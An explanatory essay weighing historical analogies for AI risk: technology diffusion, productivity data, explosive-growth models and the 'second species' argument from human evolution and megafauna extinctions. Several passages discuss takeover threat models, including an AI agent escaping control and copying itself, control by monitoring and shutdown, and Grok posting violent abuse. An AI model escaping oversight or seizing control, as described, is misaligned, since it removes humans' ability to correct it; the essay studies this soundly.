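The step from methods to products is easy to underestimate because it has become very short in some fields. DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours of playing against itself to learn to play chess better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through a loop, in which better technology allowed more driving, which produced more data, which improved the technology. But that loop took over two decades, because developers could not let unsafe cars learn by crashing on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most important uses of AI to be more like driving than like chess. They also think test scores lead people to underestimate the difficulty.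 OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, and much of a lawyer's work has no single correct answer.

American air traffic control, which has nothing to do with AI, is their clearest example of delayed adaptation. It still runs on mid-20th-century technology, although everyone can see the problems this causes.

The stages matter for safety because, in Narayanan and Kapoor's view, harm comes from deploying AI. If so, a sudden jump in capability would not cause a sudden jump in harm, and firms, regulators and courts would have many chances to step in. They say this would hold even if AI began improving itself, since the obstacles lie outside the AI system and a better design would not remove them. In a footnote to the guide, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

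#### The evidence from prediction software

Their main evidence about high-stakes uses comes from their own earlier research. They listed about 50 ways in which organizations use software to predict what individuals will do, or what will happen to them, and then make decisions about them. Examples include predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime and whether a child is at risk of abuse. Most of these programs use decades-old statistical techniques, such as regression on a few hand-picked facts. None used the kind of model that powers modern chatbots.

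Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for this. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to find its mistakes before people depend on it. Epic, a medical records company, sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which was a very good sign of sepsis in the test data because antibiotics are the treatment, but is no help when nobody has yet spotted the infection.

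This is good evidence that institutions are slow to hand important decisions to complex software, and that they have reason to be. It is weaker evidence about AI as a whole, because in all 50 uses an organization has to buy the software and take responsibility for it.

### The reply from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses humans. In the project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. In July 2025, for example, the social network X updated its built-in chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, and millions of people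 kept using it to check facts after it returned.

The AI Futures Project also argues that chatbots spread differently from earlier software. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign a contract, connect the tool to its records and train its staff. A doctor who wants a second look at a treatment plan can type it into a chatbot between patients. Doctors and legal professionals often use AI without asking their institutions. The AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

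Narayanan and Kapoor reply in the guide that such figures lump serious uses together with trivial ones. A survey by the American Medical Association also found that most doctors used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12 percent said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such second opinions sensible, because even an unreliable assistant can catch errors, and add that malpractice law still discourages doctors from leaving the decision to the chatbot.

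The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor want to measure how many hours people use AI and what they use it for. Alexander and his colleagues doubt that hours of use show how important AI is. In April 2025, several news outlets suggested that White House staff had asked a chatbot how to set tariff rates, since popular chatbots recommended the same odd formula the White House had used. The government denied it, but if an official did do this, a few minutes of chatbot use affected world trade.

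The reply is strongest on AI companies, governments and armed forces, the adopters that matter most to its forecast. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use AI better than anyone, and have a strong incentive to use it in their own research. In one survey, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. In the summer of 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Alexander and his colleagues accept that factories will adopt AI more slowly, especially where it needs robots.

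People who fear AI catastrophe are less troubled by the example of self-driving cars. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the two decades that machines needed cannot be a fixed limit on how long learning to drive takes. They think the machines were slow because they learn much less than people do from each hour of experience, and they see no reason for that to remain true. The objection is fair, although a machine that learned faster would still have to convince regulators and insurers that it was safe.

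### Adoption and productivity in 2025 and 2026

A great many people now use AI. In 2025, 54.6 percent of American adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, 10 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*. (The St. Louis Fed is one of the regional banks of the US central bank.) The same series of surveys measures how much people use it at work. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives these figures:

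| United States | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which they used it | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours it saved, by their own estimate | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Both sides can find support in how generative AI has spread. Less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, about two in five workers used generative AI in a given week, but just over 6 percent of work hours involved it. If that share kept rising at the same rate, it would take about 35 years to reach half. But new technologies rarely spread at a steady rate. Electric motors took 16 years from their first use in a factory to reach about 5 percent of factory power, then gained 20 points in the next ten years. Generative AI reached a similar share of work hours in less than a quarter of those 16 years. The comparison is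 rough, because an "assisted" hour may include only one question to a chatbot, while a factory motor ran all day.

The personal computer is a closer comparison. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared how quickly people adopted generative AI, the PC and the internet after the first mass-market product of each was launched. Generative AI spread about as fast as the PC at work, and faster than both the PC and the internet when home use was included. Narayanan and Kapoor object that PCs were expensive and chatbots are free to try, so a person who bought a PC was probably more committed to using it. They make a similar objection to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT gained 100 million users in about two months. Most of those users were curious early adopters, and a year later the total had apparently only doubled.

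The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. This shows that people can have access to a capability and not use it. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. Before that, users had to pick the model from a menu, and OpenAI removed this barrier with one update. Factories switching to electricity could not have replaced their shafts and belts that quickly.

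Use of AI is also shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that AI use reaches at least a fifth of workers in more than 80 percent of occupations, but at least half of workers in only 40 percent of occupations and under 3 percent of job tasks. Estimates for firms depend heavily on how adoption is measured. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares a survey in which about 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 with another in which firms that had adopted it employed 78 percent of the labor force. The figures differ partly because the lower one counts all firms equally, regardless of size. The surveys also word their questions differently and ask different people.

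The economy may already be benefiting from AI. American labor productivity grew by 2.16 percent a year from late 2022 to mid-2025, compared with 1.43 percent a year from 2015 to 2019, according to St. Louis Fed figures reported by Quality Digest. The faster growth added a little under 2 percent to output per hour over the whole period. The bank's researchers estimate that time saved by generative AI could account for up to 1.3 percentage points of that gain, but the estimate relies on workers' own reports, and some of the saved time goes into breaks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that productivity grew faster in industries that used more AI, in both Europe and the United States, but did not establish that AI was the cause. If even half of the estimated effect is real, AI has shown up in the productivity statistics much sooner than electricity did.

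#### Programmers and AI companies

AI has spread furthest in software, so that is the best place to see whether fast adoption brings fast results. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with records of which AI tools they used. They compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised coding activity by 40 percent. Adding agents that write code in conversation with the programmer brought the total gain to 140 percent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 percent.

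The gains shrank at each later step. The number of projects rose by 50 percent and the number of released versions by 30 percent. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose moderately, but people did not spend more time using apps overall.

Demirer and colleagues explain this with the idea of a weak link. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and get it to users, and extra code is of little use if those steps don't speed up too. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another, and 0.25 is low. A worked example shows how much it matters. Suppose that AI effort *A* and human effort *H* start out equal and equally important. The standard formula for output with this elasticity is

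output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *A* rises by 180 percent while *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24 percent. If *A* became infinite, output would rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are an assumption for the example, but the result is close to the 30 percent that the researchers observed.

This is some of the best evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the bottleneck appeared even among programmers, who are keen and skilled users. But it supports them only if humans keep doing the steps that AI has not sped up, as the formula assumes. If AI systems also took over the checking and deciding, those steps would no longer hold back the rest, and the 26 percent limit would disappear.

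AI can write a large share of code without raising output much. In 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI wrote 30 percent of the company's code. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of programmers in general, in which experienced ones used AI in 27 percent of their code and less experienced ones in 37 percent. Yet AI had raised productivity by only 3.6 percent by the end of 2024, and all of the gain came from the experienced programmers.

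Alexander and his colleagues point out that nothing in particular stops AI companies from using their latest models quickly, and that the companies already do so. Research at these companies may still speed up less than the writing of code, because researchers also have to choose experiments, wait for computing time and interpret results, and any of these could slow them down. But an app developer faces different limits. A laboratory doesn't have to find customers for each experiment, so the figure of 30 percent can't simply be applied to AI research.

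### Whether the danger needs wide deployment

Productivity depends heavily on how fast the average firm adopts AI, because it is measured across the whole economy, but a catastrophe might depend on a single adopter. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that harms arise at deployment obscures this difference, because "deployment" can mean that an entire economy uses a technology or that one organization has started using it. The history of electricity shows how long a technology can take to reach wide use, but it gives no reason to expect a long wait before the first use. Edison's first customers already had electric lights in 1882.

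Slow adoption gives governments time to respond to many of AI's potential harms, because AI can't put most clerks out of work or unfairly deny loans across a country until many organizations use it. The concerned mostly fear a catastrophe that wouldn't require wide adoption. *Lab vs. Life*, from Second Thoughts, points out that in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab. This could happen with hardly anyone outside the company changing how they work, and with AI's share of American work hours still at 6 percent.

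Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge parts of this problem. They leave military AI out of their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate study, which removes one of the three adopters that the AI Futures Project considers most important. They also allow that a fairly obscure user might cause a catastrophe if an AI agent escaped control and copied itself. They answer that people can control AI with methods such as monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdown, even if its goals are imperfect. That may be right, but the slow spread of electric motors is no evidence for this engineering argument. They write in their guide that the economic and safety arguments overlap little, and that a reader can coherently accept one without the other.

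Narayanan and Kapoor argue that much valuable knowledge can come only from contact with the world, through drug trials, experiments with economic policy, or years of practice inside organizations. If an AI needed that kind of experience to become dangerous, slow diffusion would limit its abilities as well as its effects, and no laboratory could produce superintelligence on its own. Alexander and his colleagues reply that an efficient learner could pick up a great deal from the few hundred million conversations people have with ChatGPT every day. Chatbots have spread fast enough to supply those conversations, even though most firms have barely reorganized around them. Neither side yet knows how much a far better learner would gain from such conversations.

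The slow spread of technology would also offer some protection if an AI needed physical means to do lasting harm. To replace the people who run power stations and make computer chips, it would need robots and rebuilt factories, and it would face something like the delays of the 1900s. Even the AI Futures Project expects more obstacles there. These delays would not slow an AI that could do enough damage through computers already connected to the internet.

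## The agricultural and industrial revolutions and accelerating growth

Electricity transformed American factories, but it did not permanently speed up economic growth. Wynne and Derr, in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), put the growth of US output per person at about 1.9 percent a year from 1870 to 2024. That period included electrification, the internal combustion engine, computers, two world wars and the Great Depression. If none of these changed the long-run rate, it seems reasonable to expect that AI won't either.

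Growth of 1.9 percent a year can't have been going on for long. It doubles income about every 37 years, and over a thousand years it would multiply income by about 150 million. If incomes had always grown at that rate, an average person a thousand years ago would have lived on less than a tenth of a cent a year in today's money. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, pictures a million years of human history laid along a football field. On that scale, farming begins about a yard from the end, and the period since 1870 takes up the last half inch.

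A forecaster who starts in 1870 sees a steady growth rate that no invention has changed. One who starts ten thousand years ago sees world output doubling about every 900 years at first and every few decades now, and may well expect growth to jump again.

The two forecasters also measure different things. The steady line shows income per person in one rich country, while the longer record shows total world output. For most of history, extra output supported a larger population, so the total grew while the typical person stayed about as poor. The contrast therefore comes partly from what the forecasters measure and only partly from the starting date.

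### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000) is the best-known attempt to use the longer record for prediction. Hanson fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found that three periods of steady growth, which he calls modes, described the estimates well. For comparison, he added the growth of the largest animal brains.

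| Mode | Doubling time | Growth per year | Faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | almost zero | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 12% | about 145 times |

Hanson assumed the next mode would be faster than industry by one of the same three factors. Dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years (about 329 weeks) by these factors gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would double more than 22 times in a year and grow about six-million-fold.

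The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, not every 6.3. He explained the difference by saying that the industrial revolution was only half finished, so growth had further to rise. Instead, world output has since grown by roughly 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson instead used the observed doubling time of 15 years, which makes industry's growth only 60 times faster than farming's. He predicted that the economy would next double in "a week to a month". His own figures imply a slower range, from about three weeks (15 years divided by 250) to three months (15 years divided by 60).

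The projection depends even more on which formula is fitted to the data. Hanson's 1998 paper also fits a simpler formula, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller steps and matches the data almost as well. With that formula, the next doubling time could be anywhere from under three weeks to four years. Doubling every four years means growing 19 percent a year, which would be extraordinary but far less than a six-million-fold increase.

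Hanson checked both versions by refitting them to the data available up to 1900. The simpler formula predicted that world output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial mode about forty years too late. He concluded that the method is worse at predicting dates than growth rates. His preferred version puts the next jump in 1976, 1996 or 2072, depending on which earlier mode serves as the guide.

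### Fast growth without catastrophe

In *AI risk again*, a 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson names AI as the most likely cause of the next jump in growth. He predicts a transition lasting about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. The growth record also leads him to doubt the scenario of a single runaway AI system, since large parts of the world sped up together in the earlier jumps. In *What are reasonable AI fears* he gives the runaway scenario a probability of "much less than one percent". He also thinks a decade would be long enough for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems that don't do what their owners want.

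Hanson's own scenario from 2008 makes the decade less reassuring. In that scenario, the economy takes three years to go from a noticeable change to doubling annually, and then might grow a million-fold in the next two years. Nearly all the change comes at the end, when engineers would have the least time to learn from their tests.

A jump in growth that many people share can also go badly for those it leaves out. Farming communities grew so fast that they soon made up most of humanity, and Hanson treats farming as a replacement for hunting because the two competed for land and labor. In his robot economy, wages might fall too low for most people to live on. He still expects people to live comfortably off their property, and thinks robots that trade and work with humans would be unlikely to exterminate them. That depends on humans keeping their property once they no longer do much of the work.

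### How AI could restart the acceleration

The usual explanation for the past acceleration is a feedback loop. A larger economy supports more people, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. In the simplest model, the growth rate is proportional to output *Y*:

growth rate = *a* × *Y*.

Each time output doubles, the growth rate doubles too, so the next doubling takes half as long. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250, 125 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit within 2,000 years.

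Nothing real can grow to infinity, so something must break the loop first. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on the date in their paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". That date passed last month. As people became richer they had fewer children, so extra output no longer led to more people and, eventually, more inventors.

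Tom Davidson argued in 2021 that AI could restore the feedback loop. His report for Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, which doubles output in under three years. If AI can do the work of researchers and most other workers, a richer economy can build more of them. The extra AI workers produce more output and more ideas, which make it possible to build still more AI workers.

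Growth could speed up even without new ideas. Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* that factories can double the stock of physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but that more machines are of little use without more people to work with them. Suppose that capital *K* and labor *L* produce output according to

*Y* = *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3),

where the two-thirds roughly matches the share of income that rich countries pay in wages. Doubling the machines alone raises output by 26 percent, and doubling them again helps less for each machine added. If factories can also build the workers, *K* and *L* double together and so does output, however many times this happens.

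Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who later co-founded Mechanize, reviewed the arguments in 2023 and gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can replace most human labor. Like Hanson, they accept the strongest version of the argument from past growth but do not conclude that AI will probably destroy humanity.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that these models rely on a knife-edge assumption. Once machines supply all the labor, output is proportional to *K*^α, where *K* is the number of machines, and growth continues forever only if α is at least 1. If α is even slightly lower, perhaps because land or minerals are scarce, returns diminish and the explosion eventually ends. This is a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against a very large jump. With α = 0.9, the number of machines must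 double ten times before output per machine falls by half, and by then total output has grown about 500-fold.

### Poor data and failed predictions

Nobody recorded world output in 5000 B.C., so economists estimate it from population figures, which are also poor. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traced the sources of these estimates and found that later researchers had mostly reused a few older ones. Michael Kremer's influential 1993 study of population growth relied mainly on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Angus Maddison drew heavily on the same atlas for every date before 1500. Several studies that find the same acceleration may therefore be much less independent than they look.

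Hanson had 54 data points, most of them recent, to cover two million years. His doubling time for hunters comes largely from two rough figures, about 10,000 early humans at the start of the period and about four million people at the end. That increase is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. No one knows whether growth was steady in between, and the geneticists whose work he used said only that they could not rule out steady growth.

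Because the data are so thin, researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated along one smooth curve or in separate jumps. Ben Garfinkel criticizes the smooth version in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. In a reply beneath it, one commenter considers a growth rate proportional to *Y*^B. Growth is steady when B is 0 and follows the simple feedback loop above when B is 1. The commenter points out that evidence against B = 1 doesn't show that B is 0, because any value in between still produces acceleration, though slower.

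The two readings have very different implications for AI. If growth follows a smooth curve, it should have kept speeding up through the twentieth century, and in rich countries it did not. David Roodman, who modeled the long record for Open Philanthropy, answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he accepts that this one may be different. If growth comes in jumps, we should expect long steady stretches between them, and 150 years of 2 percent growth is little evidence about whether another jump is coming. Holden Karnofsky notes in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that if growth entered a new mode after the industrial revolution, it is natural to ask whether a still faster one could follow. But the human economy has made only two such jumps, far too few to estimate how often they happen.

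People have been predicting a final acceleration for more than a century. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general. He later extended it to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar but more modest mistake. *Kurzweilomics revisited*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes his forecast that the US economy would soon be able to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year without overheating. By his reasoning, growth should have reached that level from about 2002, but it stayed on its old trend.

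Optimists can fairly treat the predictions of Adams, von Foerster and Kurzweil as a small sample in which every prediction failed. These failures are good evidence against predicting a date by extrapolating an accelerating curve, but weaker evidence against Davidson's argument, which depends on machines being able to replace nearly all human labor, something they have never been able to do.

### Bottlenecks

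Economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly doubt that machines will replace nearly all labor soon. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes an article in which Jones points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Its owner isn't 100 million times more productive, which Jones blames on weak links, the same problem that limits what programmers gain from AI.

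The limit is easy to calculate. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of all inputs unlimited and free while the rest stay as they are. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1, total output rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1−σ)).

Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labor, about half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same answer when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.2. At that value, automating 90 percent of inputs would raise output by 78 percent, and automating 99 percent would roughly triple it. Output goes to infinity only as the last 1 percent disappears. People who expect AI to do almost everything can therefore make very different forecasts from people who expect it to do everything.

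In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a full model of this kind to American history. They found that past growth came mainly from handing more tasks to machines, which improve much faster than people do. They estimate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost. The estimate is shaky because they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic".

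In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth accelerates because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it accelerates slowly. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor accepts much of this reasoning but still expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. The forecasts differ mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come earlier than Jones and Tonetti are willing to consider.

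Jones also suggests a less optimistic explanation for the steady 2 percent growth. He says in the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. AI could then be the latest invention needed to maintain that rate.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent estimates of AI's effect on the US economy range from barely noticeable to explosive. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. They also asked what would happen under "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, modeled three scenarios without predicting which would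 happen.

| Estimate | Assumption | US growth |
|---|---|---|
| Wynne and Derr | A modest boost from AI | 0.3 points higher for ten years |
| Karger and colleagues, median in every group | Whatever each person expects of AI | 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | 3.5% a year |
| Jones and Tonetti | Automation continues as in the past | 2.5% a year by 2075 |
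| Jones and Tonetti | The whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry | Infinite income around 2060 |
| Jones and colleagues | Modest change | Less than 0.5 points higher by 2030 |
| Jones and colleagues | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 | 15% a year |

The economists in the survey gave low figures even though, on average, they saw a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive. Many economists cited the record of earlier general-purpose technologies, so the steady growth since 1870 shaped their forecasts even for an AI unlike anything in that period.

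Formal models have not settled the disagreement. Jones calculates that automating all cognitive work would raise output once, by 19 percent, while in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, automating less than half of it produces that much growth in about fifteen months. Much depends on how easily the rest of the economy can adjust around the work that AI takes over, and there is no historical precedent for automating so much mental work so quickly.

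An early sign of a new growth mode might be a small sector growing very fast inside a slow economy. Hanson writes that a new mode could exist for some time before it affected total growth. Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* reports an estimate that the American "AI economy" was worth about $250 billion in 2025, under 1 percent of GDP, and was growing by roughly 2,600 percent a year after adjusting for quality. At that rate, it doubles about every eleven weeks, close to the speeds Hanson projects for the whole economy. Computing has followed a similar pattern for half a century, though at a slower rate. Hanson says that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as they become limited by the size of the surrounding economy.

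### Whether explosive growth would mean more danger

The forecasters in the 2023 study disagreed sharply about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any year before 2070. Growth of 15 percent a year would double world output in five years. Rosenberg and colleagues report a median probability of 43 percent among the concerned and 2 percent among the optimists. The lowest estimate in the concerned group was 15 percent and the highest among the optimists was 11.2 percent, so the ranges did not overlap.

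It might seem to follow that anyone who expects explosive growth should also expect danger, but the forecasters did not agree on that.

| If growth passes 15 percent | Concerned | Optimists |
|---|---|---|
| More risk of existential catastrophe | 5 | 5 |
| Less risk | 6 | 2 |
| No difference | 0 | 4 |

Stella, who was concerned about AI catastrophe, thought such growth would mean that humanity had found a way to control very powerful AI. If an AI killed everyone soon after it was built, no period of fast growth would follow. Others took fast growth as a sign that dangerous AI was coming, and Hank added that a world sharing the same AI inventions might be easier to disrupt.

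Jones, by contrast, expects bottlenecks to delay explosive growth for decades, but he argues that the United States should spend far more on preventing an AI catastrophe. Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP to reduce a 0.3 percent risk of death from Covid, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least as large. He considers spending $100 billion a year, about a third of 1 percent of GDP, easy to justify.

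The bottlenecks that slow growth may offer little protection against disaster. Economists often illustrate these bottlenecks with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which needed every part to work and exploded in 1986 because one kind of rubber seal failed in the cold. Similarly, an AI might have to master nearly every task before it could multiply the world's output, but only a few before it could do enormous harm.

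## Human evolution and the fate of less intelligent species

The history of economic growth shows how much people have produced, but not who would be in control after another jump in growth. On that question, people concerned about AI catastrophe usually turn to a much older event, in which one line of apes gained power over nearly every other large animal.

### The gorilla problem

Humans and gorillas share ancestors that lived about ten million years ago. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide. Mountain gorillas had little influence on their own decline or recovery. Hunting and forest clearing had cut their number to about 250 by the early 1980s, and conservation work has since raised it above 1,000.

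Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, coined the term "gorilla problem". Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* uses it for the question of how humans could avoid ending up in the same position relative to a smarter machine as gorillas are in relative to humans. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks how people could keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control at some stage.

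Richard Ngo worked the comparison into a fuller argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. Ngo calls this the second species argument, because humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. With the historical part spelled out, it runs as follows:

1. Humans control the fate of gorillas and most other large animals, although many of those animals are stronger.
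2. This control comes from intelligence, which lets humans cooperate in large societies and build advanced technology. It does not depend on malice toward the animals.
3. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
4. Those systems will be independent agents that pursue large-scale goals.
5. Their goals will conflict with human ones.
6. As a result, they will gain control of humanity's future, as humans did of the gorillas'.

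Only the claims about humans and other animals describe the past. The other four are predictions, and Ngo says there is a significant chance that they will all come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He is most confident that AI will become much more intelligent than people and least confident that it will consist of independent agents with large-scale goals. Doubt about a single prediction can greatly lower the chance of all four. If each has an 80 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four is 41 percent. If one of them instead has a 10 percent chance, the chance of all four falls to about 5 percent.

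The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who takes the danger seriously, considers this the most succinct argument for AI risk but "very far from airtight logic".

### What happened to the large mammals

Gorillas are still alive, so they illustrate a loss of control rather than extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting study cited the large mammals that died out on most continents as an example of extinction. Svenning and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, find that 11 remain of the 57 species of plant-eating land mammals weighing a tonne or more that were alive 50,000 years ago.

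The losses varied greatly by continent. *Assessing the Causes of Late Pleistocene Extinctions on the Continents* (Barnosky, Koch and colleagues, 2004) compares how many genera (groups of closely related species) of mammals heavier than about 44 kilograms each continent lost.

| Continent | Large-mammal genera lost | Human presence |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 18% | Humans evolved there |
| Eurasia | 36% | Earlier human species for well over a million years |
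| North America | 72% | People arrived at least 15,000 years ago |
| South America | 83% | People arrived at least 14,000 years ago |
| Australia | 88% | People arrived about 50,000 years ago, or earlier |

Animals seem to have done worst where they had not lived long alongside human hunters. The timing of extinctions on islands also suggests that humans caused them. Ground sloths survived on Caribbean islands for thousands of years after disappearing from the American mainland, then died out around the time people reached the islands. In New Zealand, the giant flightless birds called moa died out within about two centuries of the first settlers' arrival around 1300, although the climate did not change much in that time.

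The rival explanation is that climate killed the large mammals, since many American species disappeared as the last ice age was ending. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021) compared dated North American fossils with climate records and estimates of human numbers. They found that large animals declined as a sharp cold spell began about 12,900 years ago, but found no clear link to human population growth. Fossil footprints at White Sands in New Mexico, which appear to be more than 20,000 years old, also suggest that people and large animals shared the continent for a long time before the extinctions.

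But many of the same kinds of animals had survived earlier ice ages, and climate doesn't easily explain why island species died out so much later than their mainland relatives. Barnosky and colleagues conclude that hunting was not the only cause everywhere, and that in the Northern Hemisphere it combined with a changing climate. Svenning and colleagues give humans a larger role. Under either account, people who fear AI catastrophe have a real precedent, though the North American extinctions are poor evidence that the arrival of humans was enough by itself to wipe out species.

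The hunters need not have intended to drive large mammals extinct. These animals breed slowly, so a small extra loss can wipe them out if it continues long enough. If a population can add at most 3 percent a year and hunters kill 4 percent, it shrinks by 1 percent a year. At that rate, a population of a million would fall to about 43 after a thousand years.

### Whether intelligence was the cause

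All these extinctions involve humans arriving in different places, so they are far from independent cases. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks at other animals of unequal intelligence that live side by side. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but leopards quite often kill them, and chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape for their own purposes. The essay's author, who disclaims any expertise, knows of no general pattern in which the smartest animal in a region controls it. Humans seem to have crossed a threshold that other animals did not, and it is an open question whether AI could cross another one above us.

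Several readers of the essay think the threshold was culture, the ability of each generation to add to what the last one knew. Modern humans existed for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and for most of that time they had far less power than they have now. One reader cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who describes European explorers dying for lack of local knowledge in places where the local people lived comfortably. Henrich also describes isolated groups that lost complex skills such as boat building when they became too small to keep them up.

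Narayanan and Kapoor make a related argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the comparison should be about power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They attribute human power to technology, because modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors yet can alter the planet's climate. They also doubt that intelligence has a definite meaning when people use it to compare species.

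Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project answer the point about definitions by citing a half-serious 2017 paper by Ben Garfinkel and others, which uses the usual objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has no single scale either, since a snake can be 40 feet long and six inches wide, but people still know that a jumbo jet is bigger than they are. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), points out that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. Humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees in every respect, but this has not helped the chimpanzees.

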